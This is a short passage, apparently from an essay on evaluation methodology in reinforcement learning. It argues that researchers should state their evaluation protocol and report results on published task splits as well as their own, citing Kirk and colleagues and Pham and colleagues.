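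Kirk and colleagues also warn that when an environment allows many protocols, researchers can evaluate methods in subtly different ways, some of which may favor one method. They ask researchers to state exactly which protocol they use and to compare their results with earlier evaluations, adding that "using a standard protocol aids reproducibility".

The two pieces of advice are compatible. Different questions justify different suites, and tests of two-armed coordination and Boolean goals need not be ranked together. But that doesn't justify splitting the same 256 tasks differently in each paper when the question is the same. A group with a good reason for its own split can also report results on a published one. Pham and colleagues used both their own split and a published one, but for different experiments, so even their main result has no equivalent on a published split.
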